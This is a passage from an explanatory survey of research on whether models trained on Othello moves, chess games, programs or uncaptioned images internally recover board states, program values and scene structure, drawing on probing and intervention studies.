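- **Iago** has the rules of ordinary Othello but scrambled move labels, so the token for d3 in one game may be the token for g7 in the other.

On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing equally among all moves, every model scored at least 0.98, including those trained on two games. In these mixed models, vectors from a probe for one game could edit the model's internal representation of the board in the other game almost as well as vectors from that game's own probe. The mixed models therefore seem to use one format to represent the board in both games.

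Ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip make this sharing difficult because the same list of moves can be legal in both and still lead to different boards. The best prediction then combines the legal moves of both games, weighted by how likely each game is. Chawla and colleagues traced much of this weighting to a small group of components in the fourth and fifth layers, which respond to squares that differ under the two rule sets. Moves legal only in ordinary Othello normally received 48% of the probability the model gave to moves legal in exactly one of the games. Adjusting these components raised this share to 68% or lowered it to 1%, depending on the direction.

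The model did not represent both the ordinary board and the DelFlank board. On long sequences that are legal in both games, a probe read the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only about 67%. Representing just the ordinary board was sensible because random DelFlank play almost never produces such sequences, so they had almost certainly come from ordinary games.

The clearest result came from Iago, the version of Othello with scrambled move labels. The directions that probes found for Iago had a similarity of only about 0.03 to those for ordinary Othello. After a rotation, which preserves all distances and angles, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for randomly shuffled directions. Rotating the model's activations at one layer during ordinary games made the remaining layers output the correct legal moves in Iago's labels. This worked almost without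 error at every layer except the last, which shows that the network had learned the relations among the squares separately from the names of the moves.

### Many local rules or one board?

A model can recover the right board without a general understanding of how discs turn over. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argued that the network computes the board with many independent rules, each covering only a small area. They could not rule out that the network also contains a more general procedure, but thought this unlikely.

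One of their examples, as Singh and colleagues summarise it, is a neuron in an early layer that roughly follows this rule: if a4 has just been played, and b4 and c4 are occupied, mark b4, c4 and d4 as the opponent's. The rule is often right, because a move at the end of a row tends to capture the discs beside it. But it does not check the colours of those discs, so it can be wrong when a4 captured only in another direction, and other rules then have to correct the mistake. The rulebook's version of *f*, by contrast, works the same way in every row, column and diagonal.

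Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move, to predict how strongly the neuron would respond. In layer 5, the sixth of the network's eight layers, these trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. When the researchers replaced these neurons and similar ones in other layers with the output of their trees, the model still predicted legal moves accurately, but it did much worse when they removed the neurons.

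Singh and colleagues also tested individual rules. A move can be legal because it traps a disc on a diagonal, for example, or because it traps one in a row. The researchers switched off the neurons that their trees linked to one of these patterns, then compared positions where only that pattern made the move legal with positions where only the other one did. For squares away from the centre, the probability of the move fell below 10% of its original value in 34.4% of the first group of positions and 7.9% of the second. So the neurons partly behave as the trees predict, but in most of the first group the move kept at least 10% of its original probability without them. Singh and colleagues also cite work by Jim Maar on mechanisms that carry changes of ownership across many moves, which short local rules do not describe.

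A commenter on Lin and colleagues' post thought a collection of heuristics may be close to the best this type of network can do. A general rule might not use fewer resources, since the network would still have to repeat it for each place on the board where it applies.

We can divide the computation into two parts, from the moves to the board and from the board to the next move. The interventions change the network's representation of the board between these parts, so they test whether the later layers use it. The results would look the same whether the earlier layers had computed the board with one general rule or with hundreds of special ones. So even if Lin and colleagues are right about how the network computes the board, that doesn't weaken the evidence that it represents one.

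Changing the model's internal record of one disc makes it predict the moves that are legal on the altered board, even when no game could reach that board. This makes it much harder to defend the version of the rival reading in which the rules lead straight from moves to predictions, without any representation of the board.

This version may still be partly true late in the game. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, it became more common for the correct legal moves to be readable from an earlier layer than the full board. This held even when they required only 90% of the board, or only the squares that made each move legal. Few empty squares remain by then, and most are legal moves, so simpler clues may often be enough. But edits to the board still changed late predictions correctly, so the network appears to use both the board and the simpler clues.

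The interventions also don't show that the network treats the board as a single object. They mostly change one square at a time, and would succeed even if the network kept 64 separate records that its other components could use. Singh and colleagues found that the network probably has no spare copy of these records in a similar form. They trained a linear probe on the activations after the sixth layer, removed the directions it used, and trained a new probe. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is what random guessing among three answers would give. This test could have missed a non-linear copy.

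### Chess, and positions unlike those in training

A model that relies on local rules may do well on familiar positions and fail on unfamiliar ones. Walker and Lyons (2026) measured this for chess in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, using 10 million games played by people online. Their models received the correct position after every move during training, whereas Othello-GPT received only moves. The results therefore show how well networks learn the update rule *f* when taught it directly, not whether an internal board emerges from predicting moves.

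A prediction counted as correct only if all 75 labels were right: the contents of the 64 squares, whose turn it was, castling and en passant rights, and the move counters. Walker and Lyons tested the models on new human games and on games of random legal moves. Every move token in the random games also appeared in the training data. The table gives results for the largest models, which have 35 to 43 million parameters each.

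| Model | Human positions exactly right | Random positions exactly right | Human games right throughout | Random games right throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96% | 72.93% | 99.61% | 4.87% |
| SLiCE | 99.95% | 73.46% | 98.97% | 4.36% |
| Mamba-3 | 99.99% | 81.13% | 99.76% | 10.83% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96% | 61.19% | 99.60% | 5.71% |

Much of this gap comes from the length of the games. The random games lasted 328 moves on average, counting each player's moves separately, and the human games only 69. The counters in a long random game reach values that rarely occur in human games, and one wrong counter makes the whole position count as wrong. When Walker and Lyons cut the random games to the same lengths as the human ones, the largest models got 96.60% to 99.03% of positions exactly right. This is much better, but the models still made at least twenty times as many errors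 as on human games.

All the models in the table except the Transformer are recurrent. They carry a compressed state from one move to the next, as in the equation s(t) = f(s(t−1), m(t)). This helped most when the models were small. With about 8 million parameters, the Transformer got 74.44% of positions from human games exactly right, while Gated DeltaNet got 99.12%. With about 18 million, all four models were above 99.8%, so their accuracy on human games barely differed.

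These results are a reason for caution when researchers train a model on human games and test its representation of the board only on more human games. The evidence from Othello is stronger in this respect because Li and colleagues trained on random play, then tested the network on an opening left out of the training games and on boards that no legal game can reach.

### Why reference remains open

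For Othello, the evidence that a model infers the state of the board is about as strong as present methods can make it. A network trained only on random legal moves, with no language and no strategy to imitate, computed which discs were on which squares and used this to predict the next move. Its activations correspond structurally to the board, in that the relations among its internal states match the relations among positions in the game.

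However, a model's internal states can share their structure with more than one thing. If 64 lamps could each be off, red or green, and switches changed them according to the rules of Othello, the internal states would match the lamps as well as they match the discs. Nothing in the training data favours the discs over the lamps.

Even within Othello, the tokens can be matched to the squares in more than one way. If we reflect the board across the diagonal from a1 to h8, d3 changes places with c4, but the starting position stays the same. Every legal game becomes another legal game that is equally likely under random play. Nothing in the data therefore connects the token "d3" with the square d3 rather than with c4. Li and colleagues list c5, d6, e3 and f4 as the opening moves, which belong to a mirror image of the standard start, but this makes no difference to their findings. The Iago result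 also supports this, since the network learned the same internal structure under two quite different sets of labels.

The researchers themselves connected this structure to particular squares by training the probes on boards labelled in the usual notation. They also chose the categories. Nanda and colleagues note that what looks like a natural feature may depend on the observer, and the switch from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours" is an example. The network predicts both players' moves and has no side, so "mine" is only a convenient name for the current player's discs.

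The researchers' labels also set the standard for whether an internal board is right or wrong. If a probe reads d4 as white after Black has opened with d3, we call this a mistake because we know the rules and which square the probe is supposed to describe. Interpretation, unlike state inference, would require that the network's state be mistaken even without us to judge it, and it is less clear whether it would be.

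The activations also cannot determine which particular game they are about, because two games with the same moves produce identical activations. Something else would have to connect them to one game, such as where the list of moves came from.

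## How models trained on programs recover what the code does

The Othello researchers labeled the squares for their probes and used those labels to judge whether a model's internal board was right. For computer programs, the machine that runs the code sets the standard, because it determines what each line does. Programmers may disagree about what a program is for, but they can run it to see what it prints.

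Here is a program of four lines, with the values that the machine holds after each one:

| Line | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| `x = 3` | 3 | none |
| `y = x` | 3 | 3 |
| `x = 4` | 4 | 3 |
| `print(y)` | 4 | 3 |

The program prints 3, because `y = x` gives y the current value of x, and changing x later does not affect y. Someone who reads `y = x` as a lasting equation, or who picks the latest number in the text, will answer 4. If we move `x = 4` above `y = x`, the program does print 4, although it contains the same tokens. To predict the output of many such programs, a model has to track the stored values or do something equivalent.

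In computer science, a trace is the sequence of states a program goes through as it runs. One exact way to define a program's meaning is as the set of its traces for all possible inputs.

The values stored in a program's variables are a hidden state, like the board behind a list of Othello moves, but a model trained on ordinary source code gains less by recovering them. An Othello model that doesn't track the board predicts less accurately at almost every move. Source code usually doesn't include the program's output, and knowing that `y` is 3 rarely does much to narrow down what a programmer will type after `x = 4`.

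### Learning what programs do from their text

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between an expression and something outside language, usually what a speaker intends to communicate. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) connects this argument with Grice's distinction between what an expression means in a language and what a speaker means by it. Bender and Koller think this distinction matters less for programming languages, which people design to be unambiguous. They take the meaning of a Java program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs.

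Bender and Koller next imagine training a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and then asking it to execute a program. The model can train for any length of time, but gets no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs. They agree that this test is absurdly unfair, and say that this is their point. Knowing what Java means includes knowing how to execute it, and the training data lack the information needed to learn that.

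Real code contains some of this information. Programmers write unit tests, short pieces of code that check whether a program gives the expected result. A line such as `assert x == 3` after `x = 3` is a clue to what the equals sign does, because programmers mostly write assertions they expect to pass. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could pick up meaning this way, but only if its developers had equipped it to identify and interpret unit tests. They think it would then have partial grounding, a link to something beyond form.

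How much could a learner get from assertions? Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned this into a mathematical question. Write ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value of an expression *e* in a context κ, the surrounding code. Their learner may ask about any two expressions in any context, and receives the answer

A(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise.

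The learner must use a finite number of questions to build a representation of each expression. It succeeds if these representations are enough to tell whether any two expressions have the same value in any context where both are valid.

This is possible if each expression keeps the same value wherever it can occur, as in arithmetic without variables. The learner goes through possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, until it finds one that equals the expression. The first match for both "2+6" and "3+5" is "8", so the two have the same value. The search always ends, because at worst it reaches the expression itself.

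Variables break this condition. In the four-line program, x is 3 at one point and 4 at another. For languages like this, Merrill and colleagues proved that assertions are not always enough. Their counterexample is a family of languages whose programs check whether a number *n* is less than a constant M. The learner is not given M, which may be infinite. Suppose it tests every *n* up to 1,000 and each is less than M. M could still be 1,001 or infinite, and these give different results for *n* = 1,001. No finite number of tests rules out every such pair.

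The theorem does not rule out working out variables from text. If the learner knows M, the problem disappears, and if *n* has an upper limit, the learner can find everything it needs about M by repeatedly halving the range. The theorem's definition of success also allows no errors, which is a stricter standard than we apply to programmers. Someone who could run these programs but not look up M would be equally stuck after any finite number of runs, so the difficulty is not specific to learning from text.

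### A robot on a grid

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, studied the question in a real network. They used Karel, a teaching language in which programs steer a robot around a grid with obstacles. Their version had an 8-by-8 grid, five instructions (`move`, `turnRight`, `turnLeft`, `putMarker` and `pickMarker`) and no loops, conditions or variables.

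They generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten instructions and ran each on five random grids. Each training text contained the five starting grids and their final grids, followed by the program, but never showed where the robot was in between. They then trained a transformer with 350 million parameters, starting from random weights, to predict the next token. The model counts as language-free because it never received any English, although the instructions look like English to us.

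After training the model, Jin and Rinard gave it 10,000 new sets of grids and had it write a program for each set. 92.4% of the programs turned all five starting grids into the right final grids. Most of this ability came in the last quarter of training. Accuracy was about 10% halfway through training and 25% after three-quarters of it, when the model was already writing varied programs.

Probes trained on the model's activations predicted three facts as the model wrote each instruction: which way the robot would be facing, how far it would be from its starting square, and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. The geometric mean of the three accuracies was 63.2% for a linear probe, 79.1% for a probe with one hidden layer, and 82.3% for a probe with two. During the second half of training, these scores rose closely in step with the share of correct programs (R² between 0.82 and 0.90).

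If the activations held only the starting grids and a list of instructions, the probes with hidden layers might have learned to execute the list themselves. Jin and Rinard tested for this by changing what the instructions mean. They kept the activations and programs the same, but recomputed the robot's path under different rules and trained new probes to read the new path. If the activations held only a list, the new probes should do as well as the old ones.

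One set of rules swaps left and right. The other reassigns all five instructions. For example, `turnRight` moves the robot forward and `move` turns it left. Suppose the robot faces north on an open grid and the program is `turnRight`, `move`. Under the original rules, it ends one square east. With left and right swapped, it ends one square west. Under the reassigned rules, it ends one square north, facing west.

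Jin and Rinard also repeated the experiment with blank grids in place of the final ones. Since the model no longer had a target result, they fed in the original random programs.

| Final grids | Probe | Original rules | Left and right swapped | All instructions reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shown | linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| shown | one hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| shown | two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |
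| hidden | linear | 54.6% | 54.2% | 47.6% |
| hidden | one hidden layer | 62.3% | 62.3% | 50.2% |
| hidden | two hidden layers | 63.8% | 63.7% | 51.3% |

When the model had the final grids, the original rules always gave the best score, and Jin and Rinard concluded that it had learned some of what Karel programs do. Their conclusion is fair, but the evidence is weaker than for Othello. Part of the advantage could come from the final grids, which show where the robot ends up under the original rules. When Jin and Rinard hid the grids, the advantage over the swapped rules almost disappeared. The activations may still have held more than a list, because a probe can obtain the swapped path by reflecting the original one.

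The probe was still more accurate with the original rules than with the reassigned ones, but the reassigned rules also made its task harder. The two marker instructions originally had no effect on anything the probe had to predict, but after the reassignment they turn the robot, so every instruction in the program affects the correct answer.

Simple recall does not explain the results either. The training programs had at least six instructions, so no training text showed the result of running only three. Yet the probe with two hidden layers read the robot's direction correctly at least 86.8% of the time after each of the first five instructions. Its accuracy for position fell from 93.3% after one instruction to 74.9% after five and 62.9% after eight. Jin and Rinard see this decline as a sign that the model executes the program and accumulates small errors, though the number of squares the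 robot could be on also grows as the program runs.

They also suggest, more boldly, that the model represents what it "intends" to write before writing it. The evidence for this is thin. For the state two instructions ahead, the best probe scored 77.3%, while repeating the true current state would score 75.6%. For one instruction ahead, the probe scored 79.2%, which is worse than the 83.9% from repeating the current state.

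In the test that Jin and Rinard call an intervention, they changed the rules that the probe had to learn but not the model's activations. Li and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, and its moves changed. Without a similar edit, the Karel experiment does not show that the model uses its record of the robot's state to choose instructions.

Bender and Koller could also object that the grids supplied the grounding. Every Karel program came with five examples of what it does, whereas the Java model in their thought experiment gets none. Jin and Rinard answer that they gave their network no special equipment for interpreting examples. It received one stream of tokens and had to learn that some of them described the effects of others. This answers the claim that a learner needs special equipment, but not the Java argument, which concerns text that doesn't show what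 programs do.

The experiment shows that "form alone" is an imprecise description of a training set. A final grid is a row of tokens, and so is the "3" that the four-line program prints. If the meaning of a program is the relation between its inputs and outputs, the text can contain both, whereas it can't contain the coconut that the word "coconut" stands for.

### Writing out every state

Meta's FAIR CodeGen team put far more of these effects into the training data. *CWM* (2025) describes their Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter language model trained partly on traces of running Python programs. A trace begins with the source code, then alternates between the values of the local variables and the next line to run. If the four-line program were part of a function, its trace would list y as 3 after `y = x`, then show only an ellipsis for y after `x = 4`, because the format abbreviates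 unchanged values. The team traced more than 120 million functions, along with solutions to programming contests and the unit tests of real software.

To measure the effect of the traces, they trained smaller, 8-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of data. Adding traces raised accuracy at predicting what short Python functions return from 44.6% to 73.9%. Accuracy at the reverse task, finding an input that gives a stated output, rose from 45.8% to 51.5%. But on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems to fix, the score barely changed, going from 18.6% to 18.4%. Fixing a program requires knowing what its users wanted it to do as well as what each line does, and a poor grasp of individual lines evidently wasn't what held these models back on this test.

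The 44.6% result is interesting because that model had no traces. It isn't equivalent to the Java experiment, though, because a large collection of text and code probably includes many programs printed alongside their output.

On the same kind of short function, the full-size model got 96.9% of the states it wrote and 88.0% of the final outputs exactly right. When it had to predict the return value in the trace format without first writing the intermediate states, it was right only 58.1% of the time. In the full trace, each new value becomes part of the text that the model reads at later steps, so the state is no longer hidden. As with the chess models that Walker and Lyons trained on correct positions, these results do not show that ordinary prediction would have taught the model the same thing.

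Code World Model also learned from natural language. Its training data include about 75 million traces that another language model had rewritten as step-by-step descriptions in English. The finished model did best when it reasoned in ordinary language before answering. It got 94.3% of outputs right this way, compared with 87.7% using full traces, but used more than twice as many tokens.

The team also tested whether models could tell if a program would ever stop. A single trace of a program that runs forever can't show that it never stops. When Code World Model answered directly, it scored 37%, worse than always answering "yes". With reasoning it reached about 94%, but so did Qwen3-32B, which is the same size and had not been trained on Meta's traces.

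### Changing the names

Renaming a program's variables doesn't change what the program does, so researchers can use renaming to test a model. If we renamed y to `four` in the example above, `print(four)` would still print 3. A model that works out what code does should give the same answer before and after the change. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025) reviews many such rewrites, from replacing names with similar words to altering the comments.

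In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested models on two collections of Python code. ClassEval has descriptive names, typically about eight characters long, while LiveCodeBench consists of contest solutions with names of about two characters. The models had to predict outputs or summarise the code, before and after the researchers replaced the names.

| Task | Code | Original names | Changed names |
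|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | ClassEval | 85.7% | 76.1% |
| Predict the output | LiveCodeBench | 85.4% | 71.2% |
| Summarise (GPT-4o) | ClassEval, whole classes | 87.3 | 58.7 |
| Summarise (GPT-4o) | LiveCodeBench | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Summarise (DeepSeek V3) | ClassEval, whole classes | 87.7 | 76.7 |
| Summarise (DeepSeek V3) | LiveCodeBench | 83.6 | 78.4 |

GPT-4o recognised one ClassEval program as the game Minesweeper from names such as `MinesweeperGame`. Without those names, it described the code line by line and never mentioned a game, which helps explain why the summaries scored lower. A human reader might do the same, because a program's purpose can't always be inferred from its behaviour. GPT-4o also graded all the summaries, including its own, so small differences between models mean little.

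The results for output prediction are more informative, since names have no effect on the output. Le and colleagues suspect that familiar names help models recall code they saw in training. The contest results fit this explanation better than the idea that models rely on the names' English meaning. Names like `a` and `n` have almost no English meaning, yet replacing them reduced accuracy more than replacing the descriptive names in ClassEval did. Even so, the models kept about five-sixths of their original accuracy on the contest code and nearly nine-tenths on ClassEval.

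*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) cites experiments by Wang and colleagues in which shuffled or misleading names lowered the performance of small code models more than random strings did. In the paper's own case study, Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model, kept plausible but wrong names when asked to turn deliberately scrambled code back into readable code. The model may still have judged correctly what the code did, since a program with a wrong name still runs correctly, but it kept the name despite what the code showed about its purpose.

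*On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) renamed local variables and also found a conflict between using helpful names and giving stable answers. It warns that such results do not identify the mechanism inside the model. A variable's name might override a value the model has computed, or the model might never have computed the value.

Probes could in principle tell these cases apart, but what models learn from English complicates their results too. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) surveys earlier work on this. It reports that Karmakar and Robbes found in 2021 that BERT, trained on English, could compete with code-trained models on some probes of code properties, so those probes can't have measured much that models learn only from code. It also reports that Troshin and Chirkova could read syntax and naming from models' activations more easily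 than whether two programs do the same thing.

Comments have a similar influence. Le and colleagues cite tests by Lam and colleagues in which misleading comments and useless extra code showed that models relied too heavily on natural language. Removing names and comments from a test still leaves Python's own English words, such as `return` and `while`, and the model has already learned from English before the test.

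The Karel model avoids all of this, but its language has no variables, so studying it cannot show whether a model trained without English would track x and y through the four-line program. Testing this would require training a network on programs that contain no prose and whose variables have meaningless names, then changing its internal record of y from 3 to 4 to see whether it predicts that the program prints 4.

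## How models trained on pictures without captions recover scenes

Many different scenes could produce the same picture, so a model that recovers a scene from a picture must also learn which scenes are likely. Othello and programs don't have this ambiguity, because a legal list of moves leads to exactly one board and running a program produces definite stored values.

### What a picture leaves open

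One account of what pictures show relies on geometrical projection. To draw a scene in linear perspective, we choose a viewpoint, imagine a pane of glass in front of it, and run a straight line from each visible point of the scene to the viewpoint. We mark the glass where each line crosses it. A marking rule determines the kind of mark, for example black for an edge and white for a surface.

The projection account uses this recipe in reverse, to interpret pictures. Abusch and Rooth, in *The Formal Semantics of Free Perception in Pictorial Narratives*, define the content of a picture P as

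⟦P⟧ = {(s, v) : proj(s, v) = P},

which is the set of all pairs of a scene *s* and a viewpoint *v* that project to P. The viewpoint is needed because a lamp can be in front of a chair from one side of a room and behind it from the other, although nothing in the room has changed.

Greenberg (2021), in *Semantics of Pictorial Space*, accepts only part of this definition. He argues that a picture's content must lie within the set but is usually narrower. A drawing of a cube is also a correct projection of countless lopsided solids, yet it depicts a cube. In 2013 he had treated projection as sufficient for accuracy, which made the content the whole set. He abandoned that view because it leaves out obvious parts of what pictures show, such as depth and shape. He now thinks that perception, context and the artist's intentions help narrow the set.

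On both versions, a picture can be accurate or inaccurate of a scene, much as a sentence can be true or false. Neither version requires the scene to have caused the picture, so a generated picture of a tree can have spatial content too. Greenberg adds that causal connections help determine which particular tree a picture is about, and a generated picture may lack these connections.

### Why likely scenes help to predict pixels

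Suppose a pinhole camera has its film 50 mm behind the hole. An object of width D at distance Z has an image 50 mm × D/Z wide. A disc 1 m across, facing the camera from 10 m away, has an image 5 mm wide. A disc 2 m across at 20 m has the same image, so the image of the disc alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

When two scenes project to the same picture, observing the picture doesn't change their relative probabilities. If small, near discs are nine times as common in the training photographs as large, distant ones, the odds that a disc is small and near are still nine to one after the model receives the picture.

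These odds affect which pixels are likely to come next. Suppose the discs are road signs on poles, with their centres level with the camera, 1.5 m above flat ground. After a model that generates the picture row by row from the top has finished the disc, it must predict how far down the pole goes. The near sign's pole meets the ground 7.5 mm below the centre of the disc (50 mm × 1.5/10), and the distant sign's pole meets it 3.75 mm below. At the row where the shorter pole would end, the best prediction is a 90% chance that the pole continues. The average penalty at this row is then about 0.33, compared with 0.69 for a model that treats the two scenes as equally likely.

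A model could learn this without representing distance, just by learning that poles under discs of this width are usually long. But recovering the distance would improve many other predictions at once, because a fence, a dog or a parked car looks twice as tall next to the near sign as it would next to the distant one. Training might still produce a large collection of separate rules instead, as Lin and colleagues argued for Othello.

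Absolute size is harder to recover. If we doubled the size of everything in a scene, along with the camera's height and its distance from each object, a pinhole camera would take exactly the same picture. Pictures without captions can therefore teach a model relative distances but not absolute ones, except through clues such as lens blur. A caption such as "model railway" could supply the scale.

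### Predicting one pixel at a time

Image GPT, described in *Generative Pretraining from Pixels* (2020), is the closest visual counterpart to a language model. To build it, Chen, Radford and colleagues shrank photographs to between 32 and 64 pixels on each side, reduced them to 512 colours, and joined the rows end to end. They then trained a transformer, almost identical in design to the language model GPT-2, to predict each pixel from the earlier ones.

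In a 32-by-32 picture, pixel 33 is directly below pixel 1, but this wasn't built into the network. It had to learn which pixels were neighbours, much as Othello-GPT had to learn which squares were neighbours.

Image GPT trained on photographs from ImageNet, which people had sorted into categories, but it did not receive the category labels. The largest version, with 6.8 billion parameters, also trained on 100 million unlabelled pictures from the web. Image GPT is a simulator in the full sense, and can generate a picture one pixel at a time.

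The researchers tested what the model had learned by training linear probes to identify a picture's category from the model's activations, averaged over all pixels. On CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures in ten categories such as ships and horses, the probe for the 1.4-billion-parameter version was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 94% for the equivalent probe on ResNet-152, a network trained with category labels. On ImageNet, which has many more categories, a probe on the largest version reached 72.0%, while the best competing method that also learned without labels reached 76.5%.

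These probes worked best on layers in the middle of the network. Using the last layer instead reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.4 percentage points. Chen, Radford and colleagues suggest that the network first gathers information about the whole picture and then uses it to predict the next pixel. They also found that probe accuracy rose during training as pixel prediction improved, as we would expect if that information helps with prediction.

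The correlation doesn't show that the model uses categories to choose pixels. Testing that would require an intervention. The probes also tested only part of scene recovery. "Horse" is a high-level property in Greenberg's terms, and a model could distinguish horses from ships by texture and outline without representing how far away they are.

### Switching objects off

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) intervened in image generators (GANs) that had each learned to generate one type of scene, such as churches, kitchens or conference rooms. The GANs trained on pictures without captions, although people had chosen the types of scene.

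In a GAN, the later layers compute the picture from the activations of earlier ones, so those activations must contain the information needed to draw every visible object. Bau and colleagues therefore asked how the network encodes objects. Each unit in a layer produces a small map of activations across the picture. For every unit, they compared the area where it was most active with the areas that a separate network had labelled as table, sofa, tree and so on.

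One unit in the dining-room model matched tables of different colours, materials and shapes, seen from different angles. Its active area and the labelled tables overlapped in 34% of the area covered by either. Such units were rare in the first layer and common in the fourth to seventh, while units in later layers mostly matched materials, edges and colours.

To test whether units like these produced the objects, Bau and colleagues selected 20 of the 512 units in one layer for each type of object and set their activations to zero. In generated conference rooms, this removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which units they switched off. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms. The researchers suggest that an object is harder to remove if nearly every scene of that type contains it.

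They also activated the door units at particular points in an image. On a church wall, this could produce a door whose size, alignment and colour suited the building. In the sky or on a tree it produced nothing, so later layers evidently combine the activation with information about its surroundings. This is good evidence that the model learned where doors belong without captions, but weaker evidence that it represents a three-dimensional scene, because a door can match the wall around it in a flat picture too.

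The object categories came from the researchers' labelling network, which had learned them from people. One unit consistently responded to the white bars above and below letterboxed pictures, but the labelling network had no category for them. A search finds only the categories that researchers include in it, as with "mine" and "yours" in Othello.

These GANs aren't simulators in the sense used here, because the generator doesn't learn by predicting data and it produces the whole picture in a single pass.

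### Sequences of pictures

Multiple views of a scene can resolve ambiguities that a single picture cannot. If the camera moves 1 m sideways, the image of the disc at 10 m shifts by 5 mm, while the image of the disc at 20 m shifts by only 2.5 mm. A model that predicts the next frame of a video therefore gains more from recovering distance than one that predicts single pictures, and has more information to recover it from.

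The Large Vision Model, a simulator like Image GPT, trained on sequences of this kind. In *Sequential Modeling Enables Scalable Learning for Large Vision Models*, Bai, Geng and colleagues (2023) turned each picture into 256 tokens from a codebook of 8,192 and joined up to 16 pictures into a "visual sentence". Some of these sentences were frames from videos, and others showed a computer-generated object from angles 15 degrees apart. Nearly 90% of the data were single pictures from the web. The largest model had 3 billion parameters and learned to predict the next token from 420 billion tokens, or 1.64 billion pictures.

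Given seven frames of a video, the model can generate an eighth. In the examples Bai and colleagues show, the new frame accounts for moving objects and camera motion. The model can also produce depth maps, which are pictures in which brightness or colour indicates distance. Given five photographs, each followed by its depth map, and then a sixth photograph, it can generate the sixth map. Larger versions of the model predicted the correct maps better.

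This ability is weak evidence that predicting ordinary pictures teaches a model about depth, because the training data contained photographs paired with depth maps, outlines of objects and drawings of human skeletons. The researchers had included the hidden state in the data, as with the program traces that Code World Model learned from. Some sequences also grouped pictures by their ImageNet category, which introduced human categories without using words.

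Bai and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models on different subsets of the data and found that single pictures, videos and annotated pictures each improved the maps the models predicted. The models therefore seem to learn something from unannotated pictures that helps with tasks such as estimating depth, even if they need other data to learn how to draw a depth map.

### Models that predict features instead of pictures

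Many of the best vision models trained without captions cannot generate pictures. They learn to predict features, which are lists of numbers that a network computes from a picture. Web-DINO, for example, learns to produce matching features for different crops of the same picture. Its output contains no pixels, so it cannot be displayed as a picture or fed back in as the next part of one. Another network could learn to turn the features into pictures, but the pair would be a different system.

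These models still provide evidence about what a model can learn from pictures without captions. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compared Web-DINO with CLIP, which learns to match pictures with their captions. CLIP had an advantage at answering questions about pictures, but earlier comparisons had often used different collections of pictures, so it was unclear whether the advantage came from the captions or the data. Fan and colleagues trained both models on the same 2 billion pictures and gave only CLIP the captions.

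To test the vision models on questions about pictures, the researchers connected each one to the language model Llama 3 through a small adapter. They trained the adapter and Llama 3 on pictures with instructions, but kept the vision model fixed. Across 16 collections of questions, CLIP mostly stopped improving beyond 3 billion parameters, while Web-DINO kept improving up to 7 billion. Web-DINO had a higher average score than CLIP from 5 billion parameters onward. CLIP remained better on questions about charts and written text, but Web-DINO largely caught up when trained on 8 billion examples instead of 2 billion.

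Web-DINO also clearly outperformed the caption-trained model on standard vision tests, including estimating depth. Captions therefore seem unnecessary for learning spatial information and may not be the best source of it.

The answers came from a system that had learned a great deal of language, so the experiment shows only that Web-DINO's features contain information that a language model can learn to use, not that Web-DINO had linked those features to words. Although Web-DINO learned without captions, language had also affected its training pictures. They came from a collection built to train CLIP, in which captions helped to determine which pictures to include. Many pictures also contained writing, such as the words on a shop sign, and training on a higher proportion of such pictures improved the answers about charts and text.

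Fan and colleagues obtained similar results with Web-MAE, which learns to reconstruct hidden parts of pictures. It answered questions about charts and text better than Web-DINO but did worse on other questions. Web-MAE is closer to a simulator than Web-DINO because it predicts parts of a picture, although it fills in missing patches rather than generating new pictures step by step.

Video models of this kind may also learn some basic physics. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) tested V-JEPA, which learns to predict the features of hidden regions in ordinary videos. The test borrows a method from research on infants, who look longer at events that violate their expectations. The researchers showed the model pairs of videos in which one video was physically impossible, for example because an object vanished. They measured how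 much the model's predicted features differed from those it computed from the video itself. Across three collections of videos, this difference was significantly larger for the impossible ones.

An object hidden behind a screen is a clear example of hidden state. To distinguish its normal return from its disappearance, a model has to keep some information about the object while none of its pixels are visible. The V-JEPA result concerns prediction error and doesn't show what form that information takes or how much physics a model can learn this way. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) is more doubtful, as its title indicates. V-JEPA predicts how the next frames would be encoded but cannot show them, so it is not a simulator.

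### Depth inside Stable Diffusion

The most detailed evidence of a recovered scene comes from Stable Diffusion, which did learn from captions. This diffusion model generates a picture from a written prompt by removing noise in steps, so it counts as a simulator only if we accept those steps as a way of running the model forward.

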